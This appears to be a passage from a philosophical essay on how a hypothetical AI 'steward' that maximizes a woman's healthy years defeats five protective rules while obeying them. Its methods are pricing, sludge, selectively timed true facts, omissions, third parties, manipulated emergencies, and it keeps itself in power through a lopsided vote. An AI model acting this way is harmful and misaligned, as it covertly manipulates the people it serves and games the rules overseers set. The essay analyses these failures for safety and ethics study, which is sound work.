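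The steward stops short of a limit only when going further would lose healthy years. Suppose Ana cycles to work in heavy traffic, which is dangerous but keeps her fit, and that taking away a fraction x of her cycling gains 0.8x − 0.5x² healthy years. The gain is largest when x is 0.8, so the steward would leave her a fifth of her cycling, and the 90% limit would make no difference. The best permitted option is therefore often extreme, but not always. Even here, the amount she keeps depends on her health and not on how much she likes cycling.

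Limits of this kind worsen the cycle of bans and substitutes, because the steward takes each substitute to its permitted extreme. If permit delays were capped at six months, the steward would delay permits for six months. Yudkowsky makes the same point about goals in general. If people foresee and prohibit one perverse solution, the best remaining solution is again likely to be an extreme one.

### Agents that settle for good enough

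An obvious reply is to build a machine that does not maximize. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on these failures, one commenter cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they pick an answer that is good enough and move on. Another commenter sees no particular reason why a mind written from scratch should share this habit. But its makers could presumably try to give it the habit, and there are several ways to do so.

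The simplest fix is to cap the score. The machine earns 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so extra water is worth nothing. But a machine that maximizes its expected score will still try to raise the probability of getting the 1. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by the institute's director, illustrates this with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, perhaps by fetching more water in case of a leak. Bostrom has a similar example, quoted in the IEET commentary, in which a sensible machine told to make a million paperclips keeps making more because it can never be certain that it has made enough.

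The makers could also cap the probability, and tell the machine to accept any plan that is, say, 95% likely to work. Bostrom answers that nothing guarantees the plan it chooses from those that pass will be one people find intuitive. Yudkowsky likewise replies that flooding the room also passes. The machine then has to choose between the passing plans on some other basis, which may favour the extreme one.

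Suppose the steward's makers tell it to accept any plan that gives Ana at least a 90% chance of 30 more healthy years. The beacon gives her 91% and the permit 95%, so both are good enough. If some routine inside the steward prefers plans that take less computing to monitor, the permit wins, because a woman at home is easier to forecast than a woman on a mountain. (Yudkowsky's own example is a routine that tries to save disk space.)

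A satisficer might also hand the work to a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips. It doesn't need to count them obsessively or turn the universe into more paperclips. But building a maximizer could be an easy way to reach 90%, and the agent's standard does not rule that out.

These arguments show that a satisficer may choose an extreme plan, but not that it usually will, so satisficing is still an improvement on maximizing. A maximizer has to take the extreme plan whenever that plan scores best. A satisficer can take any plan that scores well enough, so it chooses the extreme one only if something besides the top score leads it to.

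Another commenter in the reading group proposes a goal that he thinks has no perverse instantiation. The machine should make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. He argues that a machine that cannot understand "as usual" could not understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is fairly persuasive for paperclips, and more so because language models handle such phrases well. The proposal helps much less with the steward, whose job is to change how people's lives go. The steward's makers would have to say which changes count as disturbing Ana's life, and they are no better at that than at listing what it must not do.

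### Whether real systems search hard enough

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a very intelligent agent can have almost any goal, and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. If they were simple enough to write down, the extreme solution would be exactly what we wanted. Extreme solutions are a problem when the goal leaves something out. They are not bad in themselves, and people use optimizers partly to find designs that nobody would have thought of.

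Agar doubts that we will be in that position. He argues that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the claim that if a superintelligence forms the goal of making humanity extinct, we could probably do little to stop it. They do not show that anyone is likely to build one with that goal. He expects machines to become capable agents gradually, and he expects the same progress that creates the problem of controlling them to solve it.

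The calculation about Ana's pursuits also assumes that the steward's objective leaves out her freedom, and it doesn't show how likely that is. But a gradual arrival helps only if the early failures resemble the later ones. Yudkowsky thinks they may not because, as his happiness machine illustrated, good behaviour after a patch may last only until the agent finds better options. The ranking system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example could mislead its designer in the same way, because it improves matters before it makes them worse.

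It is also unclear whether any real machine maximizes hard enough to reach the edge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that their robot eventually gets as close as possible to the best score. MIRI uses a looser notion, "sorta-argmax", for a program that finds the best action it can with its available time and computing power. A commenter in the reading group remarks that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing.

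How much this matters depends on the extreme. Filling space with molecular faces would take extraordinary engineering, but restricting Ana's pursuits takes very little, and the harm grows steadily with the effort. If all ten pursuits are equally dangerous, a steward under the 90% limit that captured only four-fifths of the permitted gain would still take away 72% of her accessibility on average.

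How extreme the chosen plan is also depends on how the steward searches. Suppose it draws complete plans at random, restricting each pursuit by anything from 0 to 90%. A typical plan restricts the pursuits by 45% on average, and the best of a hundred such plans restricts them by about 65%. A steward that considered the ten pursuits one at a time would restrict all of them by 90% after ten easy decisions.

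In Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations, the untrained language model found nearly as many of the known loopholes as the one trained to score well. An optimizer apparently does not need to be very powerful to find a loophole, though finding one is not the same as pushing it to its limit.

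## Five protections obeyed and defeated, one at a time

The 14-month permit, the folder of true accident reports and the well-timed invitations all kept Ana off the mountain. They are near-miss actions, which break no rule in force at the time but defeat the purpose of at least one.

Developers already encounter a mild version of this. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that an AI system can satisfy a growing checklist of constraints and still flatter its users or confidently state falsehoods.

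Suppose the makers have gone back to their original five rules, and the steward runs many of the everyday services around Ana, as a mind that capable probably would. It prices insurance, plans bus routes, repairs paths, answers questions and suggests things to do. It follows R1 to R5 in all of these jobs.

### R1 and the price of climbing

R1 forbids force and threats, so that nobody's power over Ana decides what she does. The steward obeys the rule and instead has her health insurer add 3,000 euros a year to the premium of anyone who climbs in winter. Ana has only about 2,500 euros a year to spare, so she stops climbing in winter.

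The steward can present the charge as one term of a contract that she is free to decline. Yet "climb and you will pay 3,000 more" has much the same structure as a threat, since it openly makes one choice worse. If the makers extended R1 to everything that does this, they would also forbid bridge tolls and parking fines, so they will probably leave prices out.

A sensible patch would let the steward charge no more for an activity than it costs other people. If Ana's climbing costs the insurer 400 euros a year on average, a charge of 400 accurately reflects that cost. The steward complies, then offers 2,600 a year to every member who does not climb in winter. Climbing again costs Ana 3,000, the 400 premium plus the 2,600 reward she gives up, though few people would call the reward a threat.

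If the makers ban rewards as well, the steward can make the trip inconvenient. It can open the hire shop only on Tuesday mornings, schedule the first bus to reach the trailhead at eleven, when the sun has already softened the ice, and take hut bookings only by post. None of this needs to look like an obstacle, because shops and buses keep awkward hours everywhere.

### R2 and the last word

R2 forbids overriding an explicit refusal, but Ana can't refuse something she was never asked about. The steward enrols her in a winter safety plan without asking. The plan sends her position to a rescue centre and fills her calendar with other things whenever the weather looks doubtful. She can leave the plan at any time.

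Defaults of this kind can have large effects. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises the complaint that people enrolled this way get their full choice back only by making the effort to consider the form. That takes little effort for one pension form, but much more when a steward enrols Ana in forty plans a month.

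The obvious patch is to make the steward ask first. It does, but Ana can say yes with one tap, while saying no takes an eleven-page form, a phone call during office hours and a doctor's signature. Behavioural scientists call this sludge. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) define it as an intervention that impedes an action by increasing friction, and their examples include complicated cancellation procedures.

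So the makers require that refusing be as easy as agreeing. The steward now sends Ana the same question every Monday, with two buttons of equal size. A yes is permanent, while a no lasts a week. Ana opposes the plan, but suppose she presses yes one time in fifty because she is tired or distracted, or wants the message to go away. Even though the steward respects every refusal, the chance that she is still outside the plan after n weeks is 0.98ⁿ, which is 35% after one year and 4% after three.

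The makers then add a rule that a refusal lasts as long as a consent. Ana permanently refuses the winter safety plan, and the steward offers her the mountain wellbeing plan, which differs in one clause. A refusal covers only what the person refused, so somebody has to specify how different the next proposal must be to count as new. If Ana tried to refuse all plans of this kind in advance, she would have to describe the kind, and she is no better able to do that than the makers were.

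Even when each question is honest, there can be too many for a person to answer. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person accepts online would take 244 hours a year. Most people accept them without reading, and many of the scholars Yeung reviews doubt that this counts as consent.

### R3 and the whole truth

With the folder of accident reports, the steward chose which facts Ana saw. It can also choose when she sees them. On the Thursday before a planned climb, it mentions that two people died on the next ridge last winter. This is true, and a friend might have mentioned it too. But the friend would have done so whenever it came to mind, while the steward picks the evening when it will most affect her decision. R3 exists so that Ana can decide from a true picture. When she decides, her picture contains no falsehoods,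 but the steward has still shaped it by choosing which facts she heard and when.

The makers could require the steward to give the underlying rate whenever it mentions a danger. Suppose that one winter climbing day in 5,000 ends in death, and that Ana climbs 20 days a winter and plans to continue for 30 winters. (I invented these figures, like the others about her.) The steward can tell her that climbers survive 4,999 days out of 5,000, or that about one in nine people who climb as often and for as long as she plans to will die climbing, since 1 − (4,999/5,000)⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.11. The two statements express the same risk. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* gives a medical parallel in which patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate.

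The next patch would require both statements, and then every other fact that bears on the decision. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) reviews an objection to nudging in medicine that sets the same standard, holding that informed consent requires "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". For a Saturday on the north face, the steward's full disclosure runs to 900 pages. Ana reads four and asks the steward for a summary. Yeung describes the same problem in privacy notices, where enough detail to inform people overwhelms them, and a short, plain notice leaves out what they need to know.

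It is hard to say how much a machine can achieve by choosing its words. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference between language models and human persuaders. The newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is a poor guide to later systems. The studies also tested single messages or conversations, whereas the steward has years with Ana. The model, the design of the conversation and the topic together seemed to explain most of the large variation between studies, and a steward that knows Ana can choose the design and topic to suit her.

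### R4 and the open mountain

The steward closes nothing. One autumn a stream washes away thirty metres of the path to the north face, and the repair goes into a queue. The busiest paths reasonably come first, so this one comes last. A landslip follows. After three winters the approach takes five hours instead of two, and a winter day is too short for it. The stream and the frost have removed the option while the steward did other work.

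The makers might reword R4 to cover any act or omission that leaves somebody with fewer options, but that would cover nearly everything. Yeung repeats a philosopher's example in which I take the last seat at the bar, so you have to stand or drink somewhere else, and a liberal sees nothing wrong in that. Under the reworded rule, the steward could not repair one path before another, because a crew can only be in one place at a time. The makers will want something narrower, perhaps a duty to keep every path as passable as it was on the day the rule took effect.

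The path to the north face is now in perfect condition, but when Ana asks what she might do on Saturday, the steward lists 3,000 things she would enjoy and ranks the north face 2,911th. Yeung observes that search engine users are likewise free in theory to look at every result but in practice visit the first page or two. Facebook's news feed worked this way too. In the figures Yeung cites from 2015, an average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300.

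This near-miss will have little effect on Ana, who already knows the mountain is there. It would have far more effect on the sixteen-year-old next door, who might have become a climber but has never thought of it. A ranked list has much more influence on people whose wishes have not yet formed than on people who already know what they want.

There is no obvious patch either. A rule against burying options needs a neutral order to compare with, and no order is neutral. For example, an alphabetical list favours archery over winter climbing by putting it first.

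### R5 and the company Ana keeps

R5 forbids directly altering a brain or its values, so the steward changes what Ana experiences. It finds her two closest climbing friends excellent jobs in a city by the sea. It arranges for a neighbour to invite her to dinner with people who sail and find solo winter climbing slightly childish, and she comes to like them very much. The local school takes the steward's advice and replaces its mountain week with a lake trip. Four years later Ana sells her ice axes and tells people, sincerely, that she grew out of climbing.

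Friends and places change people all the time, and a ban on every indirect influence would forbid teaching. That is why the makers wrote "direct". It is harder to say exactly how the steward has defeated R5's purpose, which was that Ana's reasons should be her own. She has good reasons. She likes the sailors and she enjoys sailing. If chance had brought them to dinner, few people would doubt that her new tastes were hers. The difference is that somebody chose the guests in order to produce those tastes, and she doesn't know. (Whether a person is free once she has come to want only what remains to her is a problem for any definition of freedom.)

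*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies that tried to improve people's health by telling them how others behave. It found a small benefit, which disappeared after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and leave out failures. This suggests that the simpler version of this method, telling people about others, has little effect. But the steward changes who the others are, which these studies did not test.

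The makers could forbid the steward from trying to change anyone's values. But its aim was always healthy years, and it may regard Ana's new tastes as a by-product. A rule that also forbids changes it merely foresees would rule out most schooling and still leave one route open. Ana's niece is six and has no opinion about mountains. If her town has no climbing club, no climbing shop and no aunt who climbs, she may never form one. The steward would then have kept a value from forming without changing any that she already had.

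Existing law offers little help here. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), some manipulators mean well, and manipulation becomes a legal wrong only when someone proves a harm beyond a social wrong. The steward could defend itself in court with Ana's medical file, which shows three extra years of life.

### The emergency that lifts R2

The steward gains whenever R2 lapses, so it has a reason to bring about an emergency, or a state in which Ana cannot understand or weigh a decision. (This is norm avoidance: the agent breaks no rule, but arranges the facts so that the rule does not apply.)

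Suppose the steward forecasts a storm that the public bulletin has missed. Ana has not asked, and R3 forbids only false statements, so the steward keeps quiet. When the storm reaches her on the face, there is a real emergency, and the steward may now fly her down against her will and keep her in hospital until the emergency is over.

Letting her walk into the storm gives the steward a higher score, though it seems out of character for a kind agent. If the storm has a 1% chance of killing her, the expected loss is about 0.01 × 38 = 0.38 healthy years. If the fright has an even chance of ending her winter climbing, the expected gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 healthy years, so the net gain is more than a year.

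An emergency that exists mainly on paper is safer still. The officials who declare avalanche emergencies rely on the steward's forecasts. Suppose a serious avalanche has one chance in a thousand on any one slope on any one day. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one across 200 slopes and ten days is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Both numbers are correct, so the steward can largely decide whether there is an emergency by choosing how large an area and how long a period to report on.

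The steward has even more room under the exception for incapacity. It can ask Ana its question at four in the morning or an hour after bad news, or give her the 900 pages, which no human could weigh in the time available. Read literally, the exception then covers every decision too complicated for a human to understand, and a more capable steward can present more decisions that way. It might even treat her refusal as a symptom of incapacity, arguing that nobody who had weighed a one-in-nine chance of dying would accept it for a pastime.

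The makers could exclude emergencies that the steward caused, but the steward didn't cause the storm. They could also leave questions of capacity to an independent doctor, but the doctor will probably read a file that the steward prepared, even though every statement in it is true.

### The channels that all five rules leave open

The steward uses the same methods repeatedly. It makes climbing harder for Ana through expense under R1, paperwork under R2, reading under R3 and hours of walking under R4. It uses order and timing when it asks its Monday question and when it chooses a Thursday for bad news. It selects which facts and activities she sees. It acts through third parties, such as the insurer, the school and the friendly sailors, where it might attract attention by acting directly. By omission, it let the path be lost and withheld the storm warning. Sometimes it acts earlier, so that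 nobody ever asks the question or forms the wish.

Each of the five rules forbids something the steward might do to Ana, but most of these channels work through her surroundings, so patching one rule does little. If a patch bans high prices, the steward can still make an option take more time and paperwork.

Thaler and Sunstein's nudges use several of the same channels. Luo and colleagues sorted such interventions by the mental process they target and pooled 184 field trials with about 2.2 million participants. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Interventions that changed how much effort an option took had an average effect of 0.52, compared with 0.17 for those that appealed to people's own motivation. Nudges that made actions easier averaged 0.29, and sludge, which made them harder, averaged 0.26. Inconvenience alone had an effect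 of 0.67, but in only five trials. If these figures are right, the steward will influence behavior more by lengthening the walk than by praising the sofa.

They may well be too high. When Luo and colleagues corrected for publication bias, one method left the overall effect at 0.33 and another reduced it to about zero. A larger 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average at about 0.43, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, concluded from the same data that no evidence of an effect remained. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) reanalyzed the data using a model of how researchers adjust their results to reach significance, and its corrected estimate of 0.17 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

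Dung considers a comparison that avoids much of this dispute. In the published academic trials, the average nudge changed the behaviour of 8.7 people in a hundred. In 126 trials by two large American nudge units, it changed the behaviour of 1.4 in a hundred. The economists who made the comparison had the results of every trial the units ran, so the lower figure includes the failures. It seems to me the best available estimate of the small effect an ordinary nudge has.

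This is not reassuring in Ana's case. The average hides a wide spread, as the retirement plans show, and the steward does not have to use average methods. Most of the trials gave everybody the same intervention, designed in advance, whereas the steward can try something on Ana, see whether it works and change it by the weekend.

Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for influence of this kind. Her example of an ordinary nudge is a speed hump, which slows an ambulance and a joyrider alike. Her example of a hypernudge is Google Maps navigation. If a driver ignores its directions, it uses live traffic data to suggest a new route from the car's current position. It never forces the driver to follow a route, but it keeps suggesting new ones. Such a system also learns from all its users at once, so data about other climbers improves its guesses about Ana, and one change to it can reach millions of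 people.

Yeung makes an argument about how these systems work but does not measure how strongly they change behaviour. She was also concerned with companies that shape people's choices for profit, and argued that notice and individual consent are not enough to make this legitimate, whereas the steward's only aim is for Ana to live longer. Luo and colleagues separate sludge that benefits people from sludge that harms them, and the steward would classify every obstacle it puts in Ana's way as beneficial.

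### A winter in which the steward breaks no rule

Ana would climb on 20 days this winter if nobody interfered. The steward has thought of eight measures, each of which alone would reduce that number by 30%, and it can give a respectable reason for each measure.

| Measure | Channel | The steward's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer collects the true yearly cost of winter climbing in one December payment | Cost | Most claims arrive in January |
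| The first bus to the trailhead leaves at half past ten | Order and timing | Most passengers prefer it |
| Avalanche news reaches Ana on Friday evenings | Order and timing | The weekend forecast is ready by then |
| Her weekend suggestions start with indoor events | Selection | Most people choose them |
| Her climbing friends get good jobs by the sea | Third parties | They wanted the jobs |
| The town's climbing shop loses its lease to a bakery | Third parties | The bakery offered more rent |
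| The path to the north face stays last in the repair queue | Omission | Few people walk it |
| The school's winter trip goes to the lake, and the climbing club finds no new members | Prevention upstream | Fewer children get hurt |

None of the eight measures breaks R1 to R5. The steward has used no force and has done nothing that Ana had refused. Every statement is true. The mountain is open, she can order ice screws by post, and nobody has touched her brain. If each measure removes 30% of the days that the others leave, any one alone would leave her 14 of her 20 days, and all eight together leave her 20 × 0.7⁸, or about 1.2.

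A steward that chooses measures for their combined effect has no reason to pick ones that spoil the same days, though the measures might still overlap. If all of them spoiled the same six days, Ana would keep the other 14.

Much weaker measures would also work if there were enough of them. If each took away only 1.4% of her remaining climbing days, about fifty would halve her climbing. (I borrow this figure loosely from the nudge units, who count people rather than days.) Nobody knows whether nudges add up this way. People might stop noticing them, or notice and grow stubborn. We can't learn this from human officials' trials, because officials would run out of money and patience long before the fiftieth nudge, while the steward has plenty of both.

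Checking each action separately will not catch this. The first measure takes Ana from 20 days to 14, and the eighth takes her from 1.6 to 1.2. The last measure is therefore the mildest when compared with the situation just before it, although it completes the reduction. If Ana complains about the bus, the steward can point to the passengers, and if she complains about the path, it can point to the queue. She would have to complain about the combined effect of the measures over the winter, which none of the five rules covers.

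### Ordinary nudges and near-misses

A reasonable person might object that the same is true of any town. Someone has to decide when the bus leaves and which path the crew repairs first, and those decisions make some choices easier than others. A steward that refused to influence anyone could not publish a weather forecast, because forecasts affect what people do.

People often want the influence, too. Thaler (2018) gives the example of satellite navigation on a phone in *Nudge, not sludge*. You decide where to go, the app suggests routes, and you may ignore it and take a detour. Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good AI adviser to a doctor or a lawyer, whom people consult for their greater knowledge while keeping the final choice for themselves. Ana would welcome both better forecasts and the beacon.

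I think this reply is right about influence but wrong about the steward. The navigation app starts from a destination the driver typed in, while the steward has its own, and every route it suggests to Ana leads away from the mountain.

Thaler and Sunstein require that a nudge be "easy and cheap" to avoid. This test works well for a single nudge, and a town planner who sets one bus time surely passes it. But each of the steward's eight measures might pass too, since Ana could drive, ignore the Friday news and order by post. So the test has to apply to everything the steward does to the same end, taken together. Ana would have to rearrange most of her life to avoid all of it and climb as she did before.

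How easy a nudge is to resist also depends on who is doing the nudging. Dung considers whether evidence that a nudge is weak might count in its favour, since a nudge should be strong enough to do some good but weak enough to resist. He concludes that it doesn't, because some of the moral objections, such as the lack of transparency, hardly shrink when the effect does. With the steward, the danger is that the nudge may be too strong. People might easily ignore a health ministry's poster, but Ana might find it very hard to ignore after the steward has adjusted it to her two hundred times.

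Openness is the other natural test. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier dishes are displayed more prominently because many patrons want to eat well and struggle to. She accepts that such a sign may remove the manipulation, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. It would probably also weaken the nudge, since the mechanisms that nudges exploit "work best in the dark", as she quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens. *Self++* (2026), a proposed design for AI assistants, similarly lets the assistant guide a user's attention but not covertly redirect the user's goals or exploit vulnerabilities. It also requires that the user always be able to recognise, contest and revise what the assistant is doing.

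An influence on Ana is an ordinary nudge, then, if she could learn about it and the reason for it and still easily ignore it, even with everything else the steward does for the same purpose. If it depends on her ignorance, or if the combined influences are hard to escape, it is a near-miss. The beacon is an ordinary nudge. The dinner with the sailors is a near-miss because she would be furious to learn who drew up the guest list. The 2,600-euro reward is open, but it is a near-miss because turning it down would cost her too much. A notice at the edge of town explaining that the steward has arranged everything so that people climb less would be honest but not enough, because Ana, unlike a customer who dislikes the cafeteria, has nowhere else to go.

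This still leaves a case that I find difficult. Suppose the steward tells Ana frankly that it would like her to stop, gives her the risks in both forms and answers her questions for as long as she likes. She thinks about it for a week and stops. Mill thought that a person's own good was a good reason to argue with him, and nobody would object if a friend had done the same. But if the steward argues so well that nobody it talks to ever goes back to the mountain, it is no longer clear that Ana could have said no. The makers would have to check whether some climbers still refuse to stop climbing.

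## What each definition of freedom still permits

The five rules have much the same purpose, which is to keep Ana free to run her own life. So the makers might stop patching them and replace all five with one: never leave anyone less free than they are today. The steward then needs a definition of freedom. Philosophers and economists have written several, and for each one the steward will look for the way of meeting it that gives up the fewest healthy years.

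### Getting what you want

On the simplest definition, Ana is free if nothing stops her from doing what she wants. The 3,000-euro premium and the lost path now break the rule, since both keep her from a mountain she wants to climb. But the steward can make her free in this sense either by clearing the way to the mountain or by getting her to want only what she can already do.

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* attributes to Mill the definition of freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. Berlin rejects it because a man who can do little of what he wishes could make himself free by giving up his wishes. He compares this man to someone with a wounded leg who cuts it off and trains himself to want nothing that requires two legs. Worse, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" would, by this definition, liberate his subjects if he conditioned them to lose their old wishes and embrace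 the life he had invented for them.

Defenders of the definition can point to wishes that people are glad to lose. Plato reports that Sophocles said old age had freed him from love as if from a cruel master, and Berlin takes the report seriously. Many former smokers would say something similar. A rule against ever removing a wish would therefore go too far.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster studied adaptive preferences, which people form when they scale down their wants to fit what they can get. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) shows how these cause problems for measures of freedom based on what people want. Suppose Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but a new government bans medical schools and he comes to prefer farming. One way to compare his options before and after the ban is to pool them, pick the job he likes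 best, and check which set contains it. By his old preferences, the ban made him less free, because only the earlier set includes being a doctor, but by his new preferences it didn't, because both sets include farming.

Some economists reply that the measure should use the preferences it would be reasonable for Bob to hold. Costella objects that nobody agrees on what is reasonable, and that a person's deeper values are hard to discover. This standard would do more harm in the steward's case, because the steward could call Ana's wish to climb unreasonable.

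Costella's own answer is that freedom matters partly because people express what they care about by turning things down. So an option can add to Bob's freedom even if he would reject it, as long as it differs meaningfully from the others. This definition would stop the steward from closing the mountain after Ana has sold her ice axes, but it wouldn't stop the dinner with the sailors, since Ana now expresses what she cares about by turning the mountain down. Her change of heart also doesn't fit Costella's definition of an adaptive preference, which requires that the favourite option first become unavailable, because the mountain was open the whole time.

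### Open doors and a doorkeeper

Berlin preferred a negative definition of liberty, in which Ana is free to the extent that other people do not obstruct what she might do, whether or not she wants to do it. Under this definition, the steward can no longer make up for a closed mountain by changing her tastes.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit used Berlin's own argument against him in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Pettit argues that if Ana can't make herself free by ceasing to want what lies behind a locked door, she can't do so by flattering the doorkeeper into unlocking it either. But a definition that considers only interference has to count her as free once the flattered doorkeeper stops interfering.

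The steward can rely on people to limit their own risks without being asked. It focuses its efforts where it expects to gain the most healthy years, so it mostly ignores people who look after themselves. Ana's neighbours work this out. Once they wear the heart monitor and ask for advice before every trip, the well-timed invitations stop. Ana starts doing the same. Although nobody has blocked her way or threatened her, she keeps to easy ridges in settled weather because she suspects that climbing the north face would bring the invitations back.

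A defender of non-interference can answer that Ana has lost a combination of actions, since she can no longer climb the north face, ignore the steward's opinion, and still be left alone by it. Goldwater defends the liberal view in a broadly similar way, arguing that the cases Pettit describes as unfreedom without interference do contain interference. Goldwater holds that government regulation also interferes with people, but protects them from greater interference.

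That defence relies on the overall balance of interference, and the steward could exploit a rule that does the same. It could prevent a great deal of interference in Ana's life by keeping burglars, drunk drivers and bullying employers away from her. It could then close the mountain and still leave her with less interference overall.

### No master at all

Pettit concluded that a person is free only if their options are open and nobody has the power to close them at will, which he calls freedom as non-domination. The standard example of someone who lacks it is a slave whose kind master never interferes, because the slave does as he likes only with the master's permission. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a large measure of negative liberty, because he thought "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" were separate questions.

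The steward is a despot of this kind. On Pettit's definition, it makes Ana less free before it has done anything, because it could close the mountain tomorrow and she couldn't prevent it. The definition permits none of the near-misses, but it doesn't permit the beacon either, since the steward has the same power when it is helping.

Pettit thinks, however, that a state can interfere with people without dominating them if they control how it interferes. So the steward can meet the definition by offering people control. Every spring the town votes on whether to keep the steward, and a switch in the town hall can turn it off. The steward runs the hospital, the buses and the weather forecast, and nobody under forty has ever run any of them. It wins 97% of the vote, having counted honestly and made no false claims. The result would look the same whether people were content or couldn't imagine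 managing without it.

Probably no arrangement with a vastly more capable mind could give people the control that Pettit has in mind. People can restrain a state that is much stronger than any of them because the state consists of other people, who have to be persuaded and sometimes refuse. The steward doesn't need people's cooperation. Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion of creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement would protect Ana, but her freedom would then depend on that majority's goodwill. Several minds of similar ability, each able to block the others, would come closer to giving her that control. She would still depend on the minds never reaching an agreement with each other, and she couldn't follow their negotiations. Non-domination can come in degrees, though, and a steward with less power over fewer things would dominate her less.

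### Counting the options

Economists have tried to measure how much freedom of choice a set of options gives a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for such a ranking and called them plausible. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates them in roughly this form:

- Any two sets that contain just one option each give the same freedom, whatever the options are. The original name of this condition, which van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports, is "Indifference Between No-choice Situations".
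- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change which of them gives more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive, meaning a set that beats a second also beats anything the second beats, only one ranking meets all three conditions. Under that ranking, a set A gives at least as much freedom as a set B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A.

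The proof starts from the first condition, under which having only climbing gives the same freedom as having only sailing. By the third condition, adding cooking to both keeps them equal, so climbing and cooking give the same freedom as sailing and cooking. Having only cooking also gives the same freedom as having only painting, and adding sailing to both shows that sailing and cooking give the same freedom as sailing and painting. Climbing and cooking therefore give the same freedom as sailing and painting, and the same steps show that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom. By the second condition, climbing and cooking give more freedom than climbing alone. Adding sailing to both shows that three options give more freedom than two, and repeating this step extends the result to larger sets.

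Under this definition, the steward can close the mountain and offer Ana two new flavours of tea. She has lost one option and gained two, so she counts as freer than before. If the makers treat each of the mountain's hundred routes as a separate option, the steward can get the same result by offering a hundred and one teas.

Foster finds that the first condition is mainly responsible for the result. He weakens the other two, so that an extra option need not increase freedom and removing an option shared by two sets may change their order. The remaining rankings count options up to some number and ignore any beyond it. At one extreme the limit is one, and every set gives the same freedom. If the limit were forty, the steward would have to leave Ana forty options, but it could choose which ones. Foster also offers the best defence of counting, which is that it makes sense when we know only how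 many options there are. This defence does not cover the makers, who know much more than that about options such as tea and mountains.

An obvious repair is to count only options that differ enough from one another. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared the counting rule with rivals and, as Foster describes it, argued for considering the options' characteristics. But someone has to decide which differences matter. Suppose the steward closes the north face and builds an indoor ice wall in town. Both are cold, frozen and vertical. Ana could say at once that the wall lacks solitude and danger, but the makers would have had to put both on their list of characteristics before the steward started looking.

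Foster's other repair reintroduces preferences. His example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If the best option in a set determines its value, Jill is as free with engineering alone as with a dozen good careers including it. To avoid this, Foster considers people who do not yet know what they will want. One set gives Jill at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference she might turn out to have.

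This is an improvement, because the steward can't swap the mountain for tea while Ana might still want to climb. But it can still reduce the number of things she might come to want. Foster notes that if all of a person's possible preferences are very similar, one very good option may be enough. If Ana might instead come to want anything at all, a set of options gives her as much freedom as her present one only if it contains every option she has now. The single rule would then forbid removing any option, as R4 did, and would leave open the same channels.

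### Enough worthwhile options

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a person needs an adequate range of options to be autonomous. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there with enough food. The man can choose whether to eat now or later, and whether to scratch his ear. More choices of this kind would not give him a life of his own, so by Raz's standard the extra teas don't help the steward. Wall stresses in *Autonomy and Options* that the man lacks autonomy even if nobody pushed him. Bad luck can take away a person's control over his life as thoroughly as an enemy can, so a path lost to a stream could also count as a loss of autonomy.

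Whether it does count depends on what Ana has left. The steward gives her forty sports, interesting work, concerts, good friends and everything else one could want in a valley except danger. By any ordinary standard this is an adequate range. Someone who defends Raz's view can reply that no one is entitled to every particular option, and that towns close roads without making anyone unfree. That is true of a single road, but the steward will treat adequacy as it treated the limits on Ana's ten pursuits. It will remove the options that take away the most healthy years, which are the ones she loves, until only the minimum adequate range is left.

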